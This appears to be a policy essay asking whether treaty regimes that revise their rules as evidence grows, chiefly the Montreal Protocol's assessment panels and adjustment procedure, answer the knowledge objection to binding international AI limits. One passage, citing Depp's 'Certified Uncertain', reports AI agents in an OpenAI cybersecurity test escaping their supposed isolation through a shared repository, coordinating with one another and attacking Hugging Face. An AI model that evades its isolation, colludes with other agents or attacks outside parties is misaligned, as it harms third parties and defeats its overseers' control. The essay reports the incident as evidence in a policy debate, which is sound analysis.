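# International technology regimes that revised their rules as knowledge grew, and what they show about binding AI limits

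## The knowledge objection to binding international limits

Governments sometimes limit a technology while scientists still disagree about how much harm it does. The two best-known cases are the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the guidelines on recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms) that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976. Their drafters expected to learn more and included ways to revise the rules. The states in the ozone treaty mostly tightened their limits, while the NIH mostly loosened its own. Critics of such limits hold that no central body knows enough to bind the world's use of a new technology, and they now make this argument against proposed international limits on artificial intelligence (AI). The question is whether rules designed to be revised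 answer this objection.

### What makes a limit binding

A treaty is a written agreement between states that creates duties under international law. A government usually accepts one in two steps. An official signs the text to record the state's intention to join, and the state later becomes a party by ratifying it, often after a vote in its legislature. A treaty binds only its parties, and most treaties let a party leave after giving notice. "Binding" means that the other parties can hold a state to a legal duty, even if no one can force it to comply.

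Changing a treaty normally requires another round of ratification. An amendment binds only the states that ratify it, so some parties may be bound by the new text while others keep the old one. The Montreal Protocol also allows adjustments, which change the limits on chemicals the treaty already lists and bind every party without another ratification.

Much of what governments and companies have agreed about AI has less force than a treaty in operation. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) mention a nonbinding blueprint on military AI, which China still declined to sign, and voluntary commitments that leading AI developers made at a summit in Seoul. They also mention a treaty, a framework convention that ties AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Biden administration signed it, but signature alone did not make the United States a party. The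 recombinant DNA rules were guidelines, not a treaty, and they had force because laboratories that took NIH grants had to follow them. Other governments wrote their own versions.

An adaptive regime is a set of international rules with a standing procedure for changing them as evidence comes in. Parties can renegotiate any treaty if enough of them want to, but in an adaptive regime they have agreed beforehand how they will review the evidence and decide on changes. Such a regime often has an assessment panel, a standing group of experts who report on the evidence but do not set the rules. Some regimes have a relaxation condition, which loosens a limit once the facts meet it. All of them have a default rule, written or not, because something must apply when the parties cannot agree on a revision, and it is usually the old limit.

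### Hayek on knowledge and Collingridge on control

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the objection its classic form in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which was about whether a government could plan an economy. Hayek argued that planning would be a matter of pure logic if one mind held all the facts about resources, techniques and wants, but that these facts exist only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces scattered among separate people. The practical problem is how to put those pieces to use.

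He then separated scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, from knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place. He conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may command the best scientific knowledge available, although somebody still has to choose the experts well. Knowledge of circumstances is spread among many people. A shipper, for example, knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine stands idle. Nobody can send this knowledge to a central office as statistics, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a given decision may depend on those differences. So the decision has to rest with the "man on the spot", who learns what he needs to know about everyone else from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise on it without learning whether a mine closed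 or somebody found a new use for the metal.

Hayek's concession about experts matters a good deal for a limit on a technology. How much ozone a kilogram of some chemical destroys is a general fact that an assessment panel can establish, while whether a particular factory can clean its circuit boards without that chemical is a fact about time and place. Hayek thought the scientific share of the problem was small, but he was considering how to run a whole economy, and a limit requires less central knowledge than a plan does. Governments can cap the total and leave each user to work out which uses to give up. In Hayek's own example of a tin shortage, users would economise in the same way if a treaty had cut the supply. However, prices do not reflect a harm that neither buyer nor seller bears, and the price of a spray can did not include the damage to the ozone layer. Someone had to set the total,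 and the 1945 essay does not explain how to do that.

Hayek (2002) went further in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, the English translation of a 1968 lecture, arguing that competition produces knowledge as well as using it. Competition is worth having only because its results are unpredictable, just as nobody would hold an examination or a sporting contest if the winner were known in advance. Much of what it brings out is an ability to notice opportunities, rather than a skill that a person could report to a government agency, and people can exercise that ability only after the market has shown them what others want. If he is right, a rule that stops an activity prevents some knowledge from ever existing, which is worse than leaving existing knowledge uncollected.

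Parts of Hayek's lecture also weaken its use as an argument against every limit. He said that markets find temporary, particular facts, while scientists look for general regularities whose value can be shown over time. Whether an altered bacterium can survive outside the laboratory is a scientific question, and researchers can study it in a sealed room without an open market in the product. Hayek also admitted that nobody can verify the merits of competition in the cases that matter, because that would require already knowing the facts competition was supposed to find. People can instead compare societies that rely on competition with societies that do not. He insisted that critics judge the market against attainable alternatives rather than an ideal. By the same standard, a treaty should be compared with one that nobody revises, a patchwork of national rules or no limit at all, rather than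 with an all-knowing regulator.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, wanted society to control technology. In a 1980 book, he described a dilemma of control. Early on, people can still steer a technology, but they know too little about its social effects to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, people know little early on because a young technology is still changing shape, and its effects show only when people build it into products, deploy those products and scale them up. By then an economy has grown around the technology.

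Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they take up Collingridge's proposals for dealing with it. His main advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can find a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at low cost. He also recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies whose performance tolerates error, and making experts less dogmatic. A system of many small units is easier to change than one of a few large, specialised units.

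An adaptive regime applies this advice to rules. However, the second half of Collingridge's dilemma concerns technologies that have become hard to dislodge, while the knowledge objection concerns rules that have become hard to change. The first danger is a reason to set limits early, and the second is a reason to wait. Permitting a technology is also a decision that may need correcting, so waiting for knowledge carries its own risk. Whether a needless limit or a needless harm is easier to undo varies from case to case. A laboratory can resume a suspended experiment in a week, but it is harder to revive firms that a ban has driven out of business or to restore a depleted ozone layer.

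### Four claims, and a test for each

The knowledge objection consists of four arguments that people usually combine. Each suggests something an adaptive regime would have to do to answer it.

| Claim | What the critic holds | Test for an adaptive regime |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersal claim | Relevant knowledge lies scattered among many people, much of it unwritten, and nobody can collect it. | Do the rule-makers draw on the people who hold practical knowledge, and leave to them the choices that depend on it? |
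| Forecast claim | Nobody can foresee how a technology will develop, so a rule fixed today will fit badly tomorrow. | Do the rules change, soon enough to matter, when events depart from what the negotiators expected? |
| Discovery claim | A limit stops the trials that would show whether the limit is needed. | Does evidence about the need for the limit keep arriving while the limit holds? |
| Lock-in claim | Rules persist after the evidence for them has gone. | Do the rule-makers loosen or drop a limit once the evidence no longer supports it? |

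A regime can pass one test and fail another. Revision addresses the forecast claim most directly, since parties who plan to revise a rule don't have to foresee everything when they write it. Revision alone does much less to address the discovery claim, because it depends on evidence. If that evidence comes only from doing what the rule forbids, the parties can meet every year for decades and learn nothing. The lock-in test needs a case in which rule-makers had reason to loosen a rule. A treaty that was right to keep tightening provides little evidence of that kind, which is one reason to compare it with the DNA guidelines.

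If nobody can foresee how a technology will develop, nobody can know in advance that it will turn out harmless either, a point critics of regulation seldom make.

### The objection applied to AI

Writers who follow Hayek have applied all four claims to AI. The main example is a 2026 essay from the International Center for Law & Economics, *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*. It responds to an executive order in which President Trump directed federal agencies to develop voluntary frameworks and reporting standards for advanced AI models. The essay argues that neither Washington nor the states can regulate AI effectively, so commentators debating which of them should govern it are asking the wrong question. It claims that regulators lack the knowledge "to determine what AI should become", and that even if they had it, politics would gradually turn limited oversight into expansive control.

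The first of these reasons is a stronger objection to planning than to limits, because a government can forbid one dangerous use of AI, or require a precaution before it, without deciding what AI should become. The essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, is by Jeffrey Depp, senior counsel at the Committee for Justice, a legal advocacy group in Washington. Its opening is harsher than the committee's summary, in which Depp does not want a regulatory vacuum, asks policymakers for humility, and prefers frameworks that preserve flexibility. That puts him closer to the designers of adaptive regimes than "the answer is no" suggests, although he would surely doubt that an official body can stay flexible.

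An earlier essay, Depp's *Only Markets Can Regulate AI*, makes both the discovery and lock-in claims. Depp argues that people often learn of AI's capabilities and dangers only through use, so static rules risk "locking in errors" and preventing the discoveries that would explain the technology. He relies on market discipline instead, since a firm with unreliable products loses customers. That works for harms that customers notice and suffer themselves, but less well for harms to people who were never customers and so can't take their business elsewhere.

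Depp made his fullest case in September 2026 in *Certified Uncertain*, basing it on an accident. He recounts how OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a cybersecurity test in July, each supposedly in isolation. Roughly 1,200 of them found an unintended channel through a shared software repository and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days on site investigating, used about $400,000 in donated computing credits and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, but still had only preliminary answers. Depp concludes that no finite set of tests can certify an evolving system as safe, and that governments should not license a system based on tests of it at one point in time.

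He argues that no laboratory can list in advance the ways in which a hospital, a bank or a criminal will combine a model with local data and tools. Rival firms, he says, discover new safety techniques by trying different ones, whereas regulators "can mandate yesterday's best practices". He objects to compute thresholds, which trigger a limit or duty when training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations, because they ignore the difference between a coding assistant in a disposable sandbox and an agent that holds credentials for critical infrastructure. His argument about lock-in draws on public choice theory, the study of how incentives shape government decisions. He predicts that a voluntary test will become a convenient checkpoint and then a permanent gate that protects large firms from small ones.

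The incident supports part of the knowledge objection. Nobody had planned for agents that attack their own evaluation, and it took a trial to reveal them. But outsiders gathered the knowledge once the company gave them access, and they were hindered by missing records and by infrastructure they could not inspect. Better access rules would have fixed some of that. The discovery also harmed Hugging Face, which was not running the experiment. Depp's substitutes for licensing are contracts, insurance, independent auditors and lawsuits, most of which protect people who have a contract with the developer or can sue it.

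Some of his own evidence on discovery points the other way. He cites work on medical devices by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that firms facing product-liability suits introduced fewer new products during the years of litigation. The drop was not permanent, and the suits led firms to develop safer devices. An outright prohibition might have different effects. The lock-in prediction, that temporary rules become permanent, rests mainly on theory about incentives, but it can be tested against the history of earlier regimes.

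Other writers make the objection more briefly. The Adam Smith Institute's *We can't regulate if we don't know* argues that ignorance, which would-be planners give as their reason for acting, is a reason not to intervene and to let undirected experiment find out. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* relies on the dispersal claim, that no panel of officials could match the distributed intelligence of a free society. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, is more measured. It accepts that early legislation is sometimes sensible, but argues that the instinct to legislate more often exceeds its justification.

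Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, draw a different lesson from the same uncertainty. They would avoid overregulation in the short term while building government's capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep options open, and it takes the forecast claim seriously without treating ignorance as permanent. But it depends on the need becoming clear before the damage is done, and Collingridge thought it was hard to recognize the need that early.

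Depp and the others are writing mainly about domestic rules, and the objection is in some ways stronger against international ones. When countries keep different rules, people can compare the results and firms can work where the rules suit them. A single world rule prevents both. A treaty-making conference is also further than any national agency from the people with local knowledge.

### Rivals who cheat

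McBride and Thierer oppose binding AI treaties mainly for reasons other than ignorance about the technology. First, they argue that governments do not agree on what a "safe" or "fair" system is, and they cite research suggesting that people within a single country do not agree either. Second, they argue that compliance would be hard to verify. Nuclear weapons need components that are scarce, expensive or hard to move, which inspectors can monitor. To check a rival's AI model, inspectors would probably need deep access to the model, its data and its proprietary code, which no state or company with much at stake is likely to allow. Finally, they argue that states cheat when their security or prosperity is under threat, so a treaty would bind the United States while China and Russia caught up.

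These arguments are about incentives and trust. Verification establishes whether a party is keeping to the limit, while the knowledge objection is about whether the limit is in the right place, so the two problems need different remedies. Even a perfect procedure for revising rules would not stop a party from hiding a data centre, and inspection would not show where to set the threshold, however thorough it was. A treaty could pass all four tests in the table and still fail for the reasons McBride and Thierer give.

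The two objections overlap at one point. McBride and Thierer expect that the money, talent and computing power needed for a state-of-the-art model will quickly become much less prohibitive. If so, inspectors who can enforce a limit today by watching a few large developers may later miss most of the relevant activity, and the parties would have to revise what they monitor as well as the limit itself.

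### Why others want binding limits all the same

The case for international limits starts from harms that cross borders. Chlorine from a refrigerant released in one country thins the ozone over others, and a dangerous organism that escapes from a laboratory can spread beyond the country that licensed the work. Some people fear that AI could also cause harm across borders. The United Nations advisory body on AI concluded that "AI governance regimes must also span the globe to be effective", a claim McBride and Thierer quote in order to dispute. If one country's mistake can harm all the others, then each country that tries its own rules is experimenting on all of them, including states that would never have agreed to take part.

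Hayek's evidence for competition was a comparison between societies that use it and societies that do not. That comparison works only if the societies' fortunes are to some extent separate, as they are for most goods. But a chemical that mixes through the whole atmosphere reaches every society, so there is no unaffected society to compare with.

The argument covers only harms that spread across borders and are hard to reverse. If a hospital misconfigures an AI tool, the harm falls on its own patients, and its own country's courts and regulators can deal with it. For this sort of harm, the dispersal claim is strong and the case for a world rule is weak. An AI system that could attack computers anywhere weakens the dispersal claim and strengthens the case for a world rule. Much of the disagreement over AI treaties is therefore about which harms people have in mind. A treaty confined to a few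 cross-border dangers would need far less knowledge than the general regulation that Depp attacks.

The economist Daron Acemoglu answers the objection using Hayek's own argument. Acemoglu (2023), in a column that also ran in Diplomatic Courier as *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, reads Hayek's 1945 essay as a case for decentralisation in general, of which the free market is one form. He considers whether AI might rescue central planning by collecting the knowledge that Hayek thought nobody could collect. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig take that prospect more seriously, arguing that AI could put unwritten knowledge into usable form and so erode the advantages of decentralisation. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* describes their view and opposes it. Acemoglu thinks that AI planning misses Hayek's point, since much of the relevant information arises only as people adapt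 to change. He adds that a planner with good data may still be a tyrant. In his account, Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s and used it to extract grain from a starving region.

His second challenge is the one that matters for regulation. In 2023 he named Alphabet and Microsoft as the leaders of generative AI, and he expected a large share of humanity to get its information from the same model. Markets that concentrated may not keep knowledge dispersed. Anyone who values decentralisation for Hayek's reasons might then have to support regulation to preserve it.

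Hayek would probably have objected. A column on VoxEU, a policy site for economists, describes his theory of markets as processors of information and lists policies he opposed, including wage floors, demand management and significant public spending. But a reader can accept his theory without his politics. *The fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence* (2025), a critique in Hayek's tradition of another of Acemoglu's essays, argues that free markets and competition reduce AI's risks better than central regulation does, because AI's global supply chain has many interdependent parts.

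Acemoglu's reply shows that Hayek's argument does not rule out all regulation, but not that it permits a treaty. Acemoglu was writing about firms that had grown too central, and a treaty body would also centralise decisions. Anyone using his reasoning to defend an international limit would have to show that the limit leaves most decisions with the people who know the circumstances, and that the experts at the centre keep learning from them.

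## How the ozone treaty collects knowledge

The parties to the Montreal Protocol could ask atmospheric scientists what a chemical does to the ozone layer, but they put people from the affected industries on standing committees to learn whether factories, airlines and hospitals could manage without the chemical.

### What CFCs do to ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn and are barely toxic, so manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and solvents for cleaning electronics. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere reacts with them, so they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this radiation breaks the molecules apart and frees chlorine atoms, which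 attack ozone in a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can destroy more ozone. One atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound. Bromine, which reaches the stratosphere from the halon gases in fire extinguishers, destroys even more ozone per atom.

The chemistry of ozone depletion was plausible well before anyone could say how much ozone would be lost. A 1979 review by the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 16%, and a 1984 review estimated it at 2 to 4%. When governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, no one had convincingly measured a loss, and the convention committed them only to cooperate on research, monitoring and data exchange. Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported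 that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s, a decline that no model had predicted.

The first countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their CFC use while scientists were still arguing over whether chlorine, the sun or a shift in polar winds had caused the ozone hole. The negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their case for the treaty. That same month, research aircraft flying into the hole measured ozone falling where chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) rose. Only after the signing did scientists establish that polar winter ice clouds provide surfaces on which stable chlorine compounds react and release their chlorine.

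### What Article 6 requires

The negotiators knew that they were deciding early, so Article 6 requires the parties to assess the limits beginning in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, the parties convene panels of experts in those fields, choosing the members and setting the questions. The panels must report to the parties within a year through the secretariat, the treaty's small permanent office.

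The reports are not binding, but the parties need them before they can change the rules. Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), as now in force, lets the parties adopt new limits "based on the assessments made pursuant to Article 6", by consensus or, if that fails, by a qualified majority. On the same basis, they can correct the ozone-depleting potentials in the treaty's annexes. A substance's ozone-depleting potential is the amount of ozone that a kilogram of it destroys relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. The treaty gives halon 1301 a value of 10. A new finding about a gas can therefore change how much each kilogram of it counts against a country's limit.

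A four-year cycle would be slow by itself, but the parties also meet every year and send the panels questions between assessments, and the technology panel reports on progress annually. The current round of full assessments is due by 31 December 2026, and the parties will consider the reports, along with a synthesis, in 2027.

### Three panels and 150 volunteers

The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the state of the ozone layer and on how much of each gas is reaching the air. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers what extra ultraviolet radiation does to people, crops, oceans and materials. Hayek thought a body of well-chosen experts could command general facts of this kind.

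The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel has the harder job of reporting whether users can do without the listed chemicals, and at what cost. Five technical options committees do most of this work. They cover foams; fire suppression; the fumigant methyl bromide; medical uses and chemicals; and refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps. Their members include engineers and consultants from the industries concerned, academics and government specialists.

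More than 150 volunteer experts serve on the technology panel and its committees, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin report *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). The refrigeration committee and the medical and chemicals committee have about 40 members each.

Governments nominate the experts, but they have more control over appointments to the panel than to its committees. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026), the parties must approve the panel's members, including its committees' co-chairs. Ordinary committee members can be nominated at any time, and the co-chairs appoint them after consulting the panel. The panel also publishes a list of the expertise it lacks, and the parties have urged one another to consult it before nominating anyone. This division of control is a partial answer to Hayek's remark that somebody has to choose the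 experts well.

### Halon 1301, from the cargo hold to a decision

Halon 1301 puts out fires in aircraft engines and cargo compartments, where a crew cannot reach the flames. Developed countries had to stop producing it by 1994, except for a few permitted uses. Airlines have since relied on gas recycled from old equipment.

In July 2025, the fire suppression committee told the parties about a problem with halon 1301, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *47th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2025). International aviation rules barred the gas from the cargo compartments of new aircraft designs after 2024, but the industry was about to ask for more time. Manufacturers did not want to commit to a replacement that might soon be forbidden under restrictions on PFAS, a large family of persistent fluorine compounds. Recycled halon was also unevenly spread around the world. The committee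 asked governments to make it easier to ship recovered halon across borders, and to discourage its destruction unless it could not be reclaimed economically. The committee could not say exactly how much halon airlines would need, because demand depends on leaks and accidental discharges.

In November the parties acted on most of this. They encouraged governments to reconsider restrictions on trade in recovered halon, told the secretariat to work with the International Civil Aviation Organization, and asked the technology panel to report on where the remaining stocks were, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025).

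In July 2026 the committee reported that it expected the stock of halon to run out in 2035, give or take four years, but that aircraft designs now in production would need halon for at least 50 years. It knew of no new extinguishing agents under active development. Thirty-five submissions on alternatives had come in. The panel will assess them in its 2027 report, and the parties deferred the matter until then.

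Officials in a treaty secretariat would not have produced these figures on their own. The process took four months to go from a finding to a decision, and another eight to reach a more precise finding. It did not produce a replacement for halon, and the parties still have to decide what to do if the gas runs out before one is found.

Simpler questions take less time to settle. Canada sent the panel details of a technique that destroys unwanted refrigerants in a steam plasma. The medical and chemicals committee judged it a distinct technology, and the parties approved it in November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

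### Parson on knowledge that the limit called forth

Committees can collect only existing knowledge, but the policy scholar Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the prospect of regulation under the treaty also led firms to find out things that nobody had known.

His history starts in the 1970s, when the United States was moving against CFCs in spray cans and producers such as DuPont looked for substitutes. They largely stopped around 1980, when the threat of wider regulation receded. Early attempts to assess the alternatives did badly because the firms had the technical knowledge and every reason to stress the difficulties, and outsiders could not credibly contradict them. The firms had lacked a reason to develop substitutes, and by 1986 DuPont was saying that these could reach the market in about five years if the conditions were right.

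Once the treaty led CFC users to expect a shrinking supply, their engineers needed alternatives, and serving on a committee put them in touch with others who were looking for them. Electronics companies found that they could clean circuit boards with other liquids, or change the soldering process so that the boards did not need cleaning. The committees reported what had worked, and the parties tightened the limits in response, which led more engineers to look for alternatives. Parson gave much of the credit to how narrow the panel's questions were. Its members judged whether a given cut was technically feasible by a given date, and left governments to decide whether it was worth making.

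In Parson's account, the firms kept competing, but over how to replace CFCs. Some knowledge about better uses of CFCs presumably went undiscovered, and no one can say what it was worth.

One reason for caution is that the large producers expected to profit from regulation by selling the substitutes at higher prices, and regulation won't always be profitable. Halon 1301 is another reason. Rich countries stopped producing it more than thirty years ago, yet aircraft engines and cargo holds still depend on it, perhaps because recycled stock reduced the pressure to replace it. The prospect of regulation has also discouraged the search for a replacement, since aircraft makers are waiting to see which fluorine compounds the PFAS rules will allow. The pattern Parson described seems to require that firms believe in the limit and have some confidence that the replacement won't be restricted next.

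### CFC-11 and the air measurements

Volunteers from industry would not have told the parties about illegal production. For that the parties depended on the atmosphere.

Scientists can calculate the world's emissions of a long-lived gas from measurements of the air, without relying on production reports. If B is the total amount in the air, τ is the gas's average lifetime and E is the emissions per year, then the stratosphere destroys B/τ each year. So dB/dt = E − B/τ, which gives E = dB/dt + B/τ. Monitoring stations measure B and how fast it is changing. The lifetime of CFC-11 is about 52 years, so the air would lose about 2% of its CFC-11 a year if emissions stopped. From 2002 to 2012 it lost a little under 1% a year, and gas leaking from old foam and refrigerators accounted for most of the difference.

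Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although governments had reported production close to zero since 2006. Changes in atmospheric circulation could account for some of the slowdown, but the gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a new source in the north. Old foam could explain the rise only if it had started leaking far faster than before. Measurements of air reaching Mauna Loa in Hawaii suggested that the emissions came from eastern Asia, and the team concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

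In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The next year Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and their colleagues traced much of the source using air measurements from the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which lie downwind of eastern China. They ran atmospheric models backwards to see where the polluted air had come from. CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise.

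The parties had meanwhile asked their panels for an explanation. In 2019 a task force of the technology panel concluded that old stocks could not account for the emissions and that the likely cause was new production for foam. The Chinese government inspected foam makers and announced penalties. In 2021 two more papers in *Nature* reported that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the rise, and that eastern China accounted for a large part of the fall.

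The statistics that governments collect from firms failed completely in this case, as a follower of Hayek might have expected. Atmospheric measurements, which needed no firm's cooperation, made up for the failure because CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere and lasts for decades. About five years passed between the start of the rise in emissions and its publication. Scientists found the source partly by luck, because two good stations happened to be in the right place. Nobody had comparable instruments downwind of most of the developing world, and scientists never traced the rest of the increase with the same confidence.

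### Gaps that the parties have not closed

A similar discrepancy has already lasted longer. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. It does not harm ozone, but the parties brought it under the treaty in 2016. In 2025 the scientific and technology panels told the parties that emissions calculated from atmospheric measurements exceeded reported and estimated emissions by 9.6 to 13.3 kilotonnes, and that the panels could not explain the difference. Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes an intense argument when one delegation asked for more detail on a discrepancy in eastern China that began around 2015. Others objected to naming a region, and the parties removed the reference. A year later they encouraged governments to share emissions data voluntarily and asked the scientific panel for more analysis.

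The methyl bromide committee also faces an unexplained mismatch between government reports and studies, which suggest that 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year came from unknown sources between 2011 and 2020.

More stations would help with both. An advisory committee has chosen ten locations for new ones, giving priority to five regions that include southern Asia, southern Africa and central South America. Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam have said they are interested in hosting, and the treaty's fund for developing countries opened a channel for pilot projects in June 2026. When delegates discussed the plan that July, Saudi Arabia and India insisted that stations were voluntary and must not become a means of policing, and Iran asked whether neighbouring countries within a station's range would also have to agree to it. In November the parties could not settle the arrangements for host countries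 and adopted no decision.

The scientists know how to find the missing emissions, and the cost is modest. The parties hold back because a station that can locate a leak can also embarrass a government. The knowledge objection does not cover this ignorance, because governments have partly chosen it. The situation is closer to the verification problem that McBride and Thierer raised about AI.

### The price of using people with a stake

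Engineers who know whether a factory can do without a chemical usually work for someone who would prefer a particular answer. The parties accepted this from the start, and later adopted a code of conduct that requires panel members to disclose their interests. The problem still troubles them, and in 2025 Kuwait warned against conflicts of interest and bias in the task force that estimates how much money developing countries will need.

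PFAS are the most delicate case at present. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) noted from the November talks that nearly one-third of the gases the treaty controls can be classed as PFAS. In July 2026 the technology panel argued that the phrase "forever chemicals" misleads the public about many of these substances, and called for regulators in different places to align their rules and consider each substance's characteristics. The panel may well be right about the chemistry, but firms that make fluorinated refrigerants would like the same conclusion. When the European Union asked about it, the panel replied that it is always "policy neutral". But a call for regulators to coordinate is a policy recommendation, however mild, and goes further than Parson thought the panel should.

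The committee passes along the aviation industry's reasons for the delay on halon, which outsiders have few ways to check. The European Union told the same meeting that it was ready to approve "anything" the airline industry submitted, which suggests that regulators are not the only cause of the delay.

The best protection is probably that the industries disagree among themselves. A firm selling a substitute gains from an early deadline, while a firm still using the old chemical gains from a late one, so when both have engineers on a committee, each can catch the other's exaggerations. This works less well when a whole industry wants the same thing, and worse still when the committee is reviewing itself. The parties have talked about reorganising the panel since 2010. When asked in July 2026 about consulting its own committees on restructuring, the panel admitted possible bias. But the workload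 was also a real problem, with more substances to cover and members struggling to get their travel paid. That November, the parties restructured the medical and chemicals committee, let the foam and methyl bromide committees report every two years unless parties need more, and cut back some in-person meetings. Fewer meetings save volunteers' time but give engineers from competing firms fewer chances to compare notes, which Parson thought was much of the committees' value.

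### How far this meets the dispersal claim

The ozone committees partly avoid the loss of detail that Hayek saw in central statistics, because the parties bring in people who know the details. A fire engineer can explain, without first reducing the reason to a number, why a gas that works in a handheld extinguisher is unsuitable for a cargo hold.

The form of the limits matters as much as the committees. The treaty caps each country's total for a group of substances, weighted by ODP, and allows governments to transfer part of their production allowance to one another. Because it does not list which factories must change, the parties never needed to know the cheapest way to clean every circuit board. They could permit exceptions for essential uses, and otherwise needed to know only whether enough users could switch by a certain date. A group of 150 well-placed people can do much to answer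 that question.

The treaty's methods of collecting knowledge do not reach everyone who has it. Early in the 1990s, the large appliance makers had settled on a fluorinated gas, HFC-134a, to replace CFCs in refrigerators, and the industry regarded hydrocarbons as too flammable. Greenpeace and a struggling manufacturer in eastern Germany built a refrigerator that ran on propane and butane, and put it on sale in 1993. Competitors who had warned against it soon brought out their own. The parties have since had to limit HFC-134a because it warms the climate. The useful knowledge came from outside the firms that most people would have consulted, and it emerged because the treaty had left manufacturers free to try other substitutes.

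The treaty is now weaker at collecting knowledge from hot and poor countries. In 2026, delegates from several of them asked for more of their own experts on the panel. When Bahrain asked how one common type of air-conditioning system performs in very hot climates, the refrigeration committee answered that it had no evidence, although technicians in the Gulf service such systems every summer.

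## How the ozone treaty changes its own limits

In response to the panels' findings, the parties can adjust the limits on any chemical the treaty already lists, but they have to amend the treaty to add a new one. Between 1990 and 2018 the parties adopted adjustments at seven of their meetings and amendments at five.

### The steps of an adjustment

Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lets the parties, working from the panels' assessments, change a chemical's ODP, its global warming potential (the heat that a kilogram of it traps over a century, relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide), and the size and timing of the cuts. The paragraph does not restrict the direction of a change, so the parties can loosen a limit as well as tighten one.

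The secretariat must send a proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. At the meeting, the parties must make "every effort" to reach consensus and may vote only "as a last resort". In a vote, the proposal needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones. If it passes, the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records as its depositary, notifies every party. The change binds all of them six months after that notice, unless the parties chose another date, and no state has to ratify it.

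The parties last used the procedure in Quito in November 2018, at a meeting that 144 of them attended, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–9 November 2018* (2018). They adopted the change on 9 November, the depositary notified them on 21 December, and it took effect on 21 June 2019, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018). Counting the six months' notice required before the meeting, the procedure takes a little over a year at its fastest.

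### Who could outvote whom

The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) prints the original 1987 voting rule beside its replacement. Under the original rule, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the listed chemicals. Rich countries used most of the world's CFCs, so the largest users could block a change together, while developing countries had no such protection as a group.

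*The London Amendment (1990)* replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developed and developing countries, and created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' costs of complying. China and India, which had stayed out of the treaty, joined within the next two years. The new rule also protects developed countries. Roughly 50 of the treaty's 198 parties count as developed, so if everyone voted, about 25 of them could block a proposal that every other party supported.

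In the 1987 text, a decision to add a chemical to the treaty would "become effective" once two-thirds of the parties voting had accepted it. The paragraph also referred to the ordinary amendment procedure, so it was never clear whether such a vote would have bound parties that voted against it. The London amendment also deleted the sentence, and a state now has to ratify a limit on a new chemical before being bound by it.

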